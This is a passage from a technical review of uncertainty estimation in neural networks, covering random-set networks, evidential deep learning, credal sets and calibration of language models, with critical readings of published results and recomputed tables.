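The credal set contains every probability vector that gives each set at least its belief. Here these are the vectors $(0.9-a,\ a,\ 0.1)$ with $a$ between 0 and 0.4, a line segment on the triangle. To get a single prediction, the pignistic probability splits the mass of each set equally among its classes:

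$$\text{BetP}(k)=\sum_{A\ni k}\frac{m(A)}{|A|}.$$

| | Lower probability | Upper probability | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cat or dog | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The pignistic vector is the midpoint of the segment. A softmax network could output the same vector, so ECE computed from it does not reflect the mass on {cat, dog}, much as the mean of a Dirichlet does not reflect the amount of evidence.

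With four or more classes, a belief function can express constraints that a box credal set can't. If half the mass is on {cat, dog} and half on {car, truck}, every vector in the credal set gives the two animals a total probability of exactly 0.5. The box only bounds each class between 0 and 0.5, so it also admits a vector with 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, which leaves no probability for the vehicles.

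### How a random-set network learns beliefs

*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) replaced the softmax layer with one output between 0 and 1 for each set of classes, representing the network's belief in that set. Ten classes have 1,023 non-empty sets and 100 classes have about $10^{30}$, so the network needs a limit on how many sets it uses.

To choose the sets, the developer uses a trained network to extract features from the training images, reduces them to three dimensions and fits an ellipsoid around 95% of each class. The sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most, relative to their combined volume, are added to the single classes in the budget. Manchingal and colleagues added 20 sets for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 3,000 for ImageNet. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the method, leaves out the empty set, so the network cannot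 put mass on "none of these classes".

For a photograph of a cat, the target is 1 for every set that contains cat and 0 for every other set. With $b_A$ for the output, $t_A$ for the target and $\mathcal O$ for the budget, the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal O|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal O}\bigl[t_A\log b_A+(1-t_A)\log(1-b_A)\bigr]+\alpha M_r+\beta M_s.$$

The last two terms, $M_r$ and $M_s$, keep the outputs close to a valid belief function. They use the masses, which are computed from the beliefs by Möbius inversion, as $m(A)$ is in the generalized Hartley measure. For a pair, the mass is the belief in the pair minus the beliefs in its two members. Outputs of 0.5 for cat, 0 for dog and 0.9 for {cat, dog} give the pair a mass of 0.4. Outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would give it −0.1, but a mass can't be negative. $M_r$ penalizes negative masses, and $M_s$ penalizes a total above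 1, averaged over the batch. Both terms had a weight of 0.001. If some masses are still negative after training, the method sets them to zero and assigns any missing mass to the set of all classes.

The loss does not favor putting mass on groups of classes. For each set, the cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the frequency with which the true class falls in that set. The best output for {cat, dog} is therefore the sum of the best outputs for cat and for dog, which leaves the pair with no mass. Exact inversion also gives larger sets no mass, and both penalties are zero at this point. So a network that fully minimizes the loss returns a single probability vector, however little data it had. Any width must come from sets whose output differs from the sum of the outputs for their classes, as may happen on unfamiliar images, where training did not enforce that equality.

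The measured widths fit this account. Manchingal and colleagues use two uncertainty scores, the entropy of the pignistic vector and the gap between the upper and lower probability of the predicted class. The gap averaged 0.007 on familiar images from the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.260 on SVHN house numbers and 0.587 on Intel Image, a set of scenes such as streets and forests. The gap therefore reflects how unfamiliar the images are, but it also depends on the budget, which the developer chooses. When the network had outputs for all the sets instead of 30, the average gap rose about sevenfold on CIFAR-10, to 0.048, and rose to 0.408 on SVHN, while accuracy fell by less than a point.

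### Accuracy, calibration and foreign images

The comparison used ResNet-50 networks trained on the same schedule, and the deep ensemble had five members. The two Bayesian baselines were LB-BNN, which uses a fast approximation to the posterior, and FSVI, which approximates a distribution over functions instead of weights. The remaining baseline, ENN, is similar to the ensemble but needs less compute. The AUROC columns are labeled with the foreign images used.

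| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | SVHN AUROC | Intel Image AUROC | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet-O AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set | 93.5% | 0.0484 | 0.949 | 0.974 | 79.9% | 0.142 | 0.604 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.7% | 0.0482 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 78.8% | 0.194 | 0.554 |
| Plain softmax | 92.1% | 0.0669 | 0.931 | 0.878 | 78.6% | 0.400 | 0.543 |
| ENN | 91.6% | 0.0556 | 0.928 | 0.857 | 71.8% | 0.596 | 0.547 |
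| LB-BNN | 90.0% | 0.0585 | 0.881 | 0.822 | 72.5% | 0.581 | 0.411 |
| FSVI | 80.3% | 0.0521 | 0.806 | 0.743 | 62.6% | 0.389 | 0.506 |

On CIFAR-10 the deep ensemble has a lower ECE than the random-set network, by only 0.0002, although the paper states that the random-set network has the lowest. On MNIST the random-set network does have the lowest ECE, by the same margin.

Only ImageNet shows a large gain, and the baselines there look strange. With 78.6% accuracy, the plain network could reach an ECE of at most 0.214 through overconfidence alone. Its ECE was 0.400, so it must have been badly underconfident. Guo and colleagues had measured 0.063 for an unscaled DenseNet on the same dataset. A temperature below 1 would probably have removed much of the gap. An appendix mentions temperature scaling as a low-compute alternative to ensembles, but the comparison doesn't use it.

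The lead on OOD images is more convincing, especially on Intel Image. However, it was measured with the entropy of the pignistic vector, so the credal set did not contribute to it directly. In an ablation with vision transformers, adding outputs for a few sets of classes raised accuracy over a network with outputs for single classes only. A similar test for calibration and OOD detection would show whether the sets help there, or whether separate yes-or-no outputs for each class are enough.

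Some gains disappear in other settings. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the random-set network reached 86.8% accuracy and the plain network 87.2%. On MNIST digits with moderate noise, LB-BNN classified 95.3% correctly and the random-set network 85.4%, but the random-set network was more accurate as the noise grew. The average width also differed little between ImageNet (0.238) and ImageNet-O (0.272).

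I would not count the adversarial results as evidence of better uncertainty estimates. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10 images, the random-set network kept 60% accuracy while the plain network fell to zero. Manchingal and colleagues explain that their network is so confident on these images that the gradient is zero. But the attack works by following the gradient, so it may have failed only because there was no gradient to follow.

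### One score for every kind of prediction

That study had no Dirichlet baseline. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, included one, and proposed a single score for points, distributions and sets. They first turn every prediction into a credal set. For ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential networks, they take several sampled probability vectors and use the lowest probability that any sample gives each group of classes. The score for one image is then

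$$\mathcal E = d(y,\hat y)+\lambda\sum_A m(A)\log|A|.$$

The distance $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label to the nearest vector in the set. This equals $-\log U_y$, where $U_y$ is the upper probability of the true class. The sum is the non-specificity, which is the generalized Hartley measure with natural logarithms. Lower scores are better, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the score penalizes vague answers. Manchingal and colleagues suggest a low $\lambda$ where the system may abstain, as in screening crops for disease, and a high one where it must act, as in a self-driving car.

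The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. CreINN is the earlier interval network, and E-CNN is an older belief-function network. The scores are calculated from the two published averages for each method. The last row adds a program that always returns the set of all probability vectors.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Score, $\lambda=0.1$ | Score, $\lambda=0.5$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
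| Deep ensemble, as a set | 93.8% | 0.008 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.415 |
| CreINN | 88.4% | 0.011 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.654 |
| LB-BNN, as a set | 89.2% | 0.057 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.409 |
| Random-set | 93.0% | 0.051 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.407 |
| E-CNN | 83.5% | 0.650 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.802 |
| EDL, as a set | 59.1% | 0.049 | 0.23 | 1.14 | 2.270 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged | 93.8% | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.195 |
| Every vector allowed | none | none | 0.23 | 1.15 | 2.303 |

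Among the six set predictions that the paper ranks, the deep ensemble comes first for every tested $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and the random-set network comes first only at $\lambda=1$. Its lead over LB-BNN at that value is 0.002, which could easily be chance given how much the scores vary between images. The ranking also leaves out point predictions, such as the plain average of the ensemble, which at $\lambda=1$ scores less than half as much as the random-set network.

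At the low end, EDL, with 59% accuracy, ranks third because its sets are so large that they nearly always include a vector close to the right answer. The program that has learned nothing ranks just below EDL and above the random-set network. This happens because the first term depends only on the most favourable vector in the set.

The score also doesn't reward honest reports of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gets the best expected score at $\lambda=1$ by reporting an interval from about 0.28 to 0.72. At $\lambda=0.7$, the best report is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The score can favor precise or vague answers, but it doesn't measure whether the vagueness is justified.

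The number of samples also matters, because sets built from extremes grow as samples are added. EDL and LB-BNN had 100 samples, and the ensemble had 15 members. EDL was probably also poorly trained, since Deng and colleagues obtained 83.6% accuracy with it on CIFAR-10.

The ordinary calibration figures are easier to interpret. The ensemble's ECE was about a seventh of the random-set network's on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.038 against 0.134. In the earlier study, the same ensemble method had an ECE of 0.0482, but with five members instead of 15. The earlier paper also describes applying the softmax after averaging, which tends to give sharper predictions than averaging probabilities. The ensemble's average prediction also had a lower log loss, at 0.195. The random-set network's must have been about 0.4 or higher, because its sets were almost single points and even their most favourable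 vectors averaged 0.398.

### Combining evidential networks

Credal Deep Evidential Classification (CDEC), the first of two methods from Caprio and colleagues, trains several posterior networks and takes the mean of each predicted Dirichlet. The credal set is the convex hull of these means, that is, all their weighted averages. Because the set uses only the means, the disputed spread of the Dirichlets doesn't affect it. Its size reflects how much the networks' predictions differ, which an ordinary ensemble also measures.

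CDEC can return several labels. It picks the smallest group of classes that has at least, say, 95% probability under every network. Suppose three networks give cat, dog and fox the probabilities (0.96, 0.03, 0.01), (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The average probability of "cat or dog" is 0.957, which meets the threshold, but the third network gives it only 0.90, so CDEC returns all three classes.

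The latest version of the paper tests CDEC on MNIST, using three networks with different activation functions. It compares CDEC mainly with a restricted form of credal Bayesian deep learning, which takes the convex hull of three Bayesian networks' predictions. CDEC classified 98.1% of digits correctly and the Bayesian version 97.5%. Averaging CDEC's three networks also gave 98.1%, with 1.21 labels per image instead of CDEC's 1.34. Both methods' label sets contained the right digit more than 99.7% of the time, well above the 95% target, so CDEC's larger sets had little benefit.

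Using uncertainty to separate wrong from right predictions gave a similar result. CDEC's entropy difference had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.868 for the Bayesian version. Mutual information from the same three evidential networks reached 0.961, and an ordinary softmax ensemble reached 0.957. The main results don't include ECE, so they don't show that CDEC improves calibration.

### A width borrowed from a reference model

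Interval Deep Evidential Classification (IDEC) needs only one evidential network at prediction time. It multiplies each class probability by any factor between 1 and $1+d$, then rescales the results to sum to one. All the vectors obtainable this way form the credal set. If the network gives a group of classes probability $a$, the bounds are

$$\underline P=\frac{a}{a+(1+d)(1-a)}, \qquad \overline P=\frac{(1+d)a}{(1+d)a+1-a}.$$

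With $d=1$, a probability of 0.8 becomes an interval from 0.67 to 0.89.

Caprio and colleagues show that choosing $d$ so that the set holds 90% of the predicted Dirichlet does not work. With Dirichlet parameters $(n,n,1)$, the distribution concentrates at a single point as $n$ grows, but the third probability, though tiny, still varies by a large factor. A set defined by factors must stay wide to include that variation, so it also allows large changes in the probabilities of the other two classes.

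They instead choose $d$ by comparison with a reference model, either CDEC or the Bayesian version. On separate calibration images, which need no labels, they find the reference vector that lies furthest from the IDEC set. Its distance $D_d(x)$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between that vector and the nearest one in the set. With $m$ calibration images and an error budget $\zeta$, they take the smallest $d$ that satisfies

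$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}D_d(x_i)}{m+1}\le\zeta.$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible error on a new image. This rule, called conformal risk control, guarantees that the expected distance on a new image is at most $\zeta$. For any decision with losses between 0 and 1, IDEC therefore understates the reference model's worst-case expected loss by at most $\zeta$ on average.

The guarantee only covers agreement with the reference, so IDEC may copy a confidently wrong reference and still meet the budget. A bound on how often the returned labels contain the right one must also include the average distance from the true class probabilities to the reference set, which can't be determined from ordinary labels. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular fitted model can exceed the budget. With $\zeta=0.02$, the average distance on the MNIST test images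 was 0.0233. The guarantee is also one-sided, since a set containing every probability vector has a distance of zero.

| Reference and rule | Average distance to its reference | Labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| CDEC, expected error | 0.023 | 2.13 |
| CDEC, stricter high-probability rule | 0.014 | 3.22 |
| Bayesian, expected error | 0.018 | 5.40 |

The single network without an interval returned 1.16 labels per image and already included the right digit 99.1% of the time. Raising the budget to 0.05 gave a width of zero in all three runs. The amount of doubt therefore depends heavily on the reference and the budget.

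IDEC also uses a single $d$ for every image, so two images with the same mean prediction get the same credal set, even if one Dirichlet represents ten observations and the other a thousand. IDEC can adjust the overall amount of doubt, but it can't recover this difference in evidence. It was faster than CDEC, taking 3 milliseconds instead of 90 to compute predictions, uncertainty scores and label sets for a batch of 128 images. However, the two used different entropy formulas, and IDEC still needs the reference model for calibration.

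### Flagging noisy images without reading them

Caprio and colleagues also altered 2,000 test digits without retraining or recalibrating the models. One alteration added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipped the pixel values to the range 0 to 1. The AUROC here measures how well epistemic uncertainty separates the altered images from the originals.

| Alteration | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
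|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped noise | CDEC | 47.9% | 0.934 |
| Clipped noise | IDEC | 50.5% | 0.841 |
| Clipped noise | Bayesian | 90.3% | 0.788 |
| Shift to the right | CDEC | 61.7% | 0.925 |
| Shift to the right | Bayesian | 59.7% | 0.875 |
| Central patch covered | CDEC | 74.8% | 0.814 |
| Central patch covered | Bayesian | 71.5% | 0.756 |

Under noise, CDEC misclassified more than half the digits, but its uncertainty was still a good indicator of which images were noisy. Clipping may be part of the cause. Black pixels can't become darker, so the noise brightens the background, which is most of the image, by 0.08 on average. IDEC's average distance from its reference rose to 0.347, far above the budget of 0.02. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it requires new images to resemble the calibration images.

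The Bayesian model's lower AUROC may be reasonable, because it still classified nine out of ten noisy digits correctly and so less uncertainty was warranted. CDEC's higher score may partly reflect how badly the noise disrupted its networks. A clinic that sends every flagged scan to a specialist could still use a model like CDEC. A clinic that has to act on some of the flagged scans would need to know whether the uncertainty separates right from wrong answers among them, which this AUROC does not measure.

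## Evidential and random-set outputs in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It is therefore a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, and developers can change its last layer much as they do for image networks. Most studies so far use multiple-choice questions, where the prompt lists the options under letters and the developer keeps only the logits for the tokens A, B, C and D. An evidential output layer then has four fixed classes, and each question has one right answer to check against.

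### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning trains a general model further on examples of one task. When there are only a few thousand examples, a large model can memorize them all, and the log loss still falls as the model becomes more confident. On a question with four options, if the right option's logit is 3 higher than each of the others, its probability is 0.87. If it is 10 higher, the probability is 0.9999 and the loss is lower. Because the model no longer gets any training examples wrong, none of them push its confidence back down, although it will still make mistakes on new questions.

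Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, measured the effect on Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-C, a set of hard school science questions, it answered 68% of the test questions correctly with an ECE of 30%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 98%.

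### Limiting evidence with an information bottleneck

The plain evidential loss does not remove the incentive. With four options, evidence $e$ for the right one and none for the others, the squared error and variance add up to

$$\frac{18}{(e+4)(e+5)},$$

which keeps falling as $e$ grows. The 2018 penalty doesn't help, since it covers only the wrong options. Li and colleagues conclude that evidential models become overconfident. Their results are more mixed than that. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the plain evidential version of Llama2-7B was right 90% of the time and had an ECE of 18.7%. Overconfidence could account for at most 10 points of this, so the model was underconfident on many questions. The plain loss seems to control confidence badly in both directions.

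Their remedy, IB-EDL, makes large evidence costly. For each option the model outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ instead of one number. The method draws 20 values from the corresponding Gaussian and turns each into positive evidence with the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$. The training objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\bigl[\mathcal L_{\text{EDL}}\bigr]+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\bigl(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-2\log\sigma_j\bigr),$$

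where $\mathcal L_{\text{EDL}}$ is the squared error plus variance of the 2018 loss, averaged over the draws. The second part measures how far the Gaussians are from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1. If every question produced the standard Gaussian, the output would contain no information about the question, so this distance limits how much information gets through. That is the "information bottleneck": the model should pass on what helps to predict the answer and drop the rest. In practice the term $\mu_j^2$ matters most, because it penalizes large evidence directly.

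The weight $\beta$ then sets a rough ceiling on confidence, so it works much like a temperature. If we ignore the random draws and the penalty for suppressing the wrong options, balancing the two parts for a perfectly clear question gives evidence of about 11 and a confidence near 0.8 for $\beta=0.001$, and evidence of about 74 and a confidence of 0.96 for $\beta=0.000001$. Li and colleagues used the first value for Llama2-7B on ARC-C, where the model is right 68% of the time, and the second on SciQ, where it is right 91% of the time. They chose $\beta$ by grid search for each model and dataset, and recommend a larger value where ordinary fine-tuning gives low accuracy and high ECE.

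### Results on six question sets

The experiments covered Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six datasets, five on science or common sense and one on reading comprehension. All models used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. The table averages the published results over the six datasets. Laplace-LoRA is a Bayesian baseline that approximates the posterior over the LoRA weights, and R-EDL is the evidential variant that replaces the added 1 with a tunable constant.

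| Method | Accuracy, Llama3 | ECE, Llama2 | ECE, Llama3 | ECE, Mistral | Log loss, Llama2 | Log loss, Llama3 | Log loss, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.3% | 16.2% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 1.24 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Ensemble of three | 87.2% | 15.0% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 1.19 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 86.8% | 13.6% | 6.6% | 7.7% | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Plain EDL | 86.8% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
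| R-EDL | 87.1% | 7.3% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| IB-EDL | 87.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

IB-EDL has the lowest average ECE on all three models without losing accuracy. Log loss also shows that ordinary fine-tuning makes the probabilities worse. The ranking held when ECE was computed with more bins. On OpenBookQA with Llama3-8B, raising the number of bins from 15 to 35 increased IB-EDL's ECE from 2.3% to 4.5%, which was still the lowest.

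IB-EDL's lead over Laplace-LoRA is much smaller in log loss than in ECE, and there is no lead on Mistral-7B. Laplace-LoRA has no evidential output, but it processed only about 6 questions a second, compared with 68 for IB-EDL. Ensembles helped little, probably because members that start from the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes.

Temperature scaling is again missing as a baseline. Extreme confidence at nearly unchanged accuracy is the fault that a single temperature corrects best, and IB-EDL already has a weight tuned for each dataset. An ordinary softmax model with the same penalty on its logits would be a second useful control. Without these two comparisons, the results show that fine-tuned models need something to restrain their confidence, but not that it has to be a Dirichlet.

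### Other questions and wrong labels

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA and tested its calibration on three other datasets. IB-EDL's ECE was between 4.5% and 5.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 9.6% to 27.9%. However, in this test they also corrected IB-EDL by subtracting a multiple of $\sigma_j$ from each Dirichlet parameter. The multiples for the three test sets were −1, 3 and −5. They recommend choosing the multiple from the calibration curve on training or validation data, but a single training set would give only one value. The use of three different values suggests that the choice relied on information about each test set, which a developer facing unfamiliar questions would not have.

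The same models did well at detecting questions from other datasets. For the easier science questions of ARC-E, IB-EDL's vacuity gave an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.581 for the highest probability after ordinary fine-tuning. This separation may not be desirable, because the IB-EDL model answered 88% of the ARC-E questions correctly and 89% of the familiar ones, so there was little reason for its uncertainty to be higher on ARC-E.

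In another experiment, Li and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 30% of the training questions and tested on correct labels. IB-EDL limited the loss of accuracy. On ARC-C, for example, Llama3-8B reached 68.5% with it and 57.7% without it. Li and colleagues rank only the evidential methods by ECE, because they consider the other methods' loss of accuracy too large. In the full tables, ordinary fine-tuning had a lower ECE than IB-EDL on five of the six datasets for each of the three models. IB-EDL had the lower log loss in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

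ECE is hard to interpret in this experiment because the models were trained on noisy labels and tested on clean ones. A model that has learned the noisy data perfectly should be about 70% to 78% confident, depending on whether a random label can happen to be the right one. On SciQ, the ordinary Llama3-8B had an accuracy of 92.6% and an ECE of 16.3%, which suggests an average confidence of about 76%. It had learned the noise rate almost exactly, and its ECE was high only because the test labels were clean. By the same calculation, IB-EDL was about 68% confident and plain EDL only 45%, so plain EDL was badly underconfident even for the data it was trained on.

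### Logits of an untuned model as evidence

Fine-tuning is not always possible, and some methods estimate evidence from a model without changing it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, start from the problem that a low token probability can mean either that a model lacks the relevant knowledge or that it has learned several good answers. When asked to name a US president, Llama 2 gives its most likely first word a probability of only 0.377, because it has learned the names of many presidents. When asked about the fate of the universe, it is highly confident, because it has learned only one hypothesis.

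LogTokU uses the largest token logits directly as Dirichlet parameters. It calculates aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy under the Dirichlet, and epistemic uncertainty as the vacuity after adding one to each logit.

Logits of 20 and 18 give the same softmax probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 30 and 28, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. If larger logits do mean that the model saw more relevant text in training, the epistemic uncertainty recovers information that the softmax discards.

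The justification for that "if" is weak. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the log loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine their common level. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but rewrite the loss as an evidential loss plus a remainder, and interpret the remainder as a constraint on the size of the logits during training. The two parts still add up to the original loss, so their effects on the logits' common level cancel. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidential Transformation Network* that, for a sufficiently flexible model and separable data, the log loss can approach zero whether the total evidence stays finite or grows without limit, so ordinary training doesn't determine the total.

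The logits might still be informative for reasons outside the loss, such as weights shared between contexts, and LogTokU did well in practice. Ma and colleagues tested it with six Llama models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They calculated each token's reliability as one divided by the product of its two uncertainties, and scored each answer by its least reliable tokens. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was between 0.70 and 0.80, and for every model it was 2 to 8 points higher than with the entropy of the token probabilities. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored between 0.49 and 0.63. These figures measure only how well the scores rank answers, and they don't isolate the contribution of the logits' overall size, because the reliability score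 also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun and colleagues keep the model frozen and train a small network that reads its last hidden state and rescales the logits differently for each input. They then turn the rescaled logits into a Dirichlet distribution. They report better uncertainty estimates than earlier add-on methods for image classifiers and question answering, with no loss of accuracy. But, as in other evidential losses, their training target assigns the same total evidence to every example, and the developer chooses that total. In the supplement, they describe the benefits as "largely empirical rather than theoretical" and note that multiplying the logits by a single number is often enough. This makes the method similar to temperature scaling with a temperature that varies with the input.

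*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) addresses closed models, whose logits outsiders can't see. It trains an open proxy model to reproduce the closed model's answers and treats the proxy's logits as evidence. This requires a further assumption, because even if a model's logits reflected how much it had learned about a subject, the proxy's logits would reflect the proxy's own training.

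### Probability for a set of answers

A random-set language model assigns probability to sets of tokens, just as random-set image networks assign it to sets of classes. After "The capital of Australia is", it might put some of its probability on the pair "Canberra or Sydney". A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $2^{32{,}000}$ subsets, so the model can use only a small selection of them.

Four answer options form only 15 non-empty sets, so a model can use them all. In *XU-RS* (September 2026), Achara, Sultana and colleagues built classifiers of this kind from SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B and trained them on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They measured epistemic uncertainty by credal width, the gap between an answer's upper and lower probability.

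The two classifiers answered 49.3% and 45.7% of the 1,273 test questions correctly. Width separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.634 for SmolLM3 and 0.598 for Llama. The ordinary probability of the chosen answer reached 0.680 and 0.671, so using it instead of width would have been a better way to catch errors. The main results don't include ECE or a comparison with a softmax classifier, so they can't show whether random sets improve calibration.

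Part of the width comes from a repair step. As in the image networks, the method converts the predicted lower probabilities into masses and sets negative masses to zero. Every test prediction contained negative masses, and the remaining masses added up to more than one on 96% to almost 100% of questions, depending on the model. The method therefore divides each mass by the total, which makes one answer's width depend on unrelated sets. In an example from the paper, the pair "B or C" and the single answer A each have a mass of 0.6 before the division, which gives C a width of 0.5. Raising only A's mass to 0.9 reduces C's width to 0.4.

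The frequent repairs are expected if this loss, like that of the image networks, favours leaving no mass on groups of answers. The masses on single answers then already sum to one, so any positive error on a group pushes the total above one.

Achara and colleagues mainly wanted to find which words in a question account for the width. Their method gradually changes the prompt's numerical representation from that of other questions to that of the actual one, and records how sensitive the width is to each token along the way. On a scale from 0 to 1, blanking out the highest-ranked token changed the width by 0.038 more than blanking out a random one for SmolLM3, and by 0.045 more for Llama. The highest-ranked tokens therefore influence the width, but this doesn't establish that they are medically relevant.

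An experiment with invented diseases shows how fragile such explanations are. Each question had one version with a decisive test result and one without. In one pair, adding the result reduced the width by 0.479. The method had to align the two prompts' tokens to compare them, and after alignment the difference was an increase of 0.003. The attributions added up almost perfectly to that increase instead of the original reduction. The test result received 53% of the attribution when the aligned prompt was the starting point, but 2% when ordinary training questions were used instead.

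### Asking the model for a range

Users of closed models can ask for probabilities in the prompt. In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask the model for the smallest plausible and largest defensible probability of each possible answer. If the lower probabilities sum to more than 1, they ask again. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities.

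This score doesn't use the upper probabilities, and it differs from the chance of error. A model that gives each of two answers a lower probability of 0.5 has a score of zero because its output leaves no uncertainty about the odds, but it will be wrong half the time if only one answer is right.

The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 questions from each dataset. MMLU-Pro questions come with answer options. The other two datasets have open questions, so the model first proposes candidate answers, and the table includes only those questions with one correct answer. The last row uses the spread between five separate runs of the same model.

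| Request | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Confidence for top four answers | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Lower and upper probability | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Spread of five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |

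Asking for a range instead of a single confidence makes almost no difference for GPT-5 but adds four to five points for Gemini. Some of Gemini's gain also appears when it gives a single confidence for each of four answers, so considering the alternatives may account for part of the improvement.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the ranges respond to the right kind of uncertainty. They gave GPT-5-mini examples of a secret rule for transforming words, which shifted letters through the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front. They also made some output letters lowercase at random. Adding more random lowercase left the range-based score nearly flat, as it should, because knowing the rule can't remove this randomness. Adding more examples lowered the score, roughly in proportion to the model's errors, while the single stated confidence failed to improve. The usual evidential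 losses fail to produce uncertainty that shrinks with more information, although the examples in this test were in the prompt and not in the training data.

None of this shows that the ranges are calibrated, because Yang and colleagues report rankings and correlations, not how often the true frequency falls inside a stated range. For uncertainty expressed in words, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models order probability words much as people do, but attach higher probabilities to them. Larger models did not reliably correct this bias.

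### From a token to a claim

Almost all the calibration evidence for evidential outputs in language models comes from lettered answers and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues leave text generation to future work, partly because researchers haven't settled how to measure uncertainty there. Each letter stands for one claim, but a free-form answer can express the same claim in different tokens. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". A model's output can be uncertain between these two wordings without being uncertain about the price. Evidence spread over several tokens then measures uncertainty about wording, and a set such as "10 or $" doesn't represent ignorance of the price.

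Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning avoids this problem but has others. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a small model's sampled answers to a maths question all agree on the same wrong result, so their meanings show no uncertainty. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a small sample can also miss meanings that would appear in a larger one. Even with a perfect count of meanings, the tester must decide when a paragraph counts as correct before comparing confidence with how often answers are correct. On TruthfulQA, Ma and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its automatic similarity score was above 0.5, and a different cut-off would have changed which answers counted as errors.

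## Credal sets judged by coverage

A credal set is right about an input if it contains the input's true class probabilities. Neither ECE nor OOD detection tests this. A direct test requires inputs whose true class probabilities are known, at least roughly. On the two main datasets that come close to meeting this requirement, the sets from most established methods contain the true probabilities less than half the time.

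### Coverage and width

Write $p^*(x)$ for the true class probabilities of input $x$ and $\mathcal K(x)$ for the predicted set. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the set contains the truth:

$$C = P\bigl(p^*(X) \in \mathcal K(X)\bigr).$$

A program that always returns every possible vector has a coverage of 1, so the size of the sets has to count as well. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, measure it by efficiency, which is one minus the average width of the class intervals:

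$$E = 1 - \mathbb E\Bigl[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(U_k(X)-L_k(X)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

They count one predictor as better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one.

A credal network's coverage should at least exceed its average width, because a program that ignores its input can make the two equal. Suppose the program returns every possible vector for a random 40% of inputs and an arbitrary single vector for the rest. Its coverage and average width are both 0.4, and a credal network with the same figures does no better.

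Averaging interval width over classes also makes sets look smaller when there are many classes. If an image could be a cat or a dog, with a probability interval from 0.2 to 0.8 for each and zero probability for the other eight classes, the average width is only 0.12.

### Votes in place of the truth

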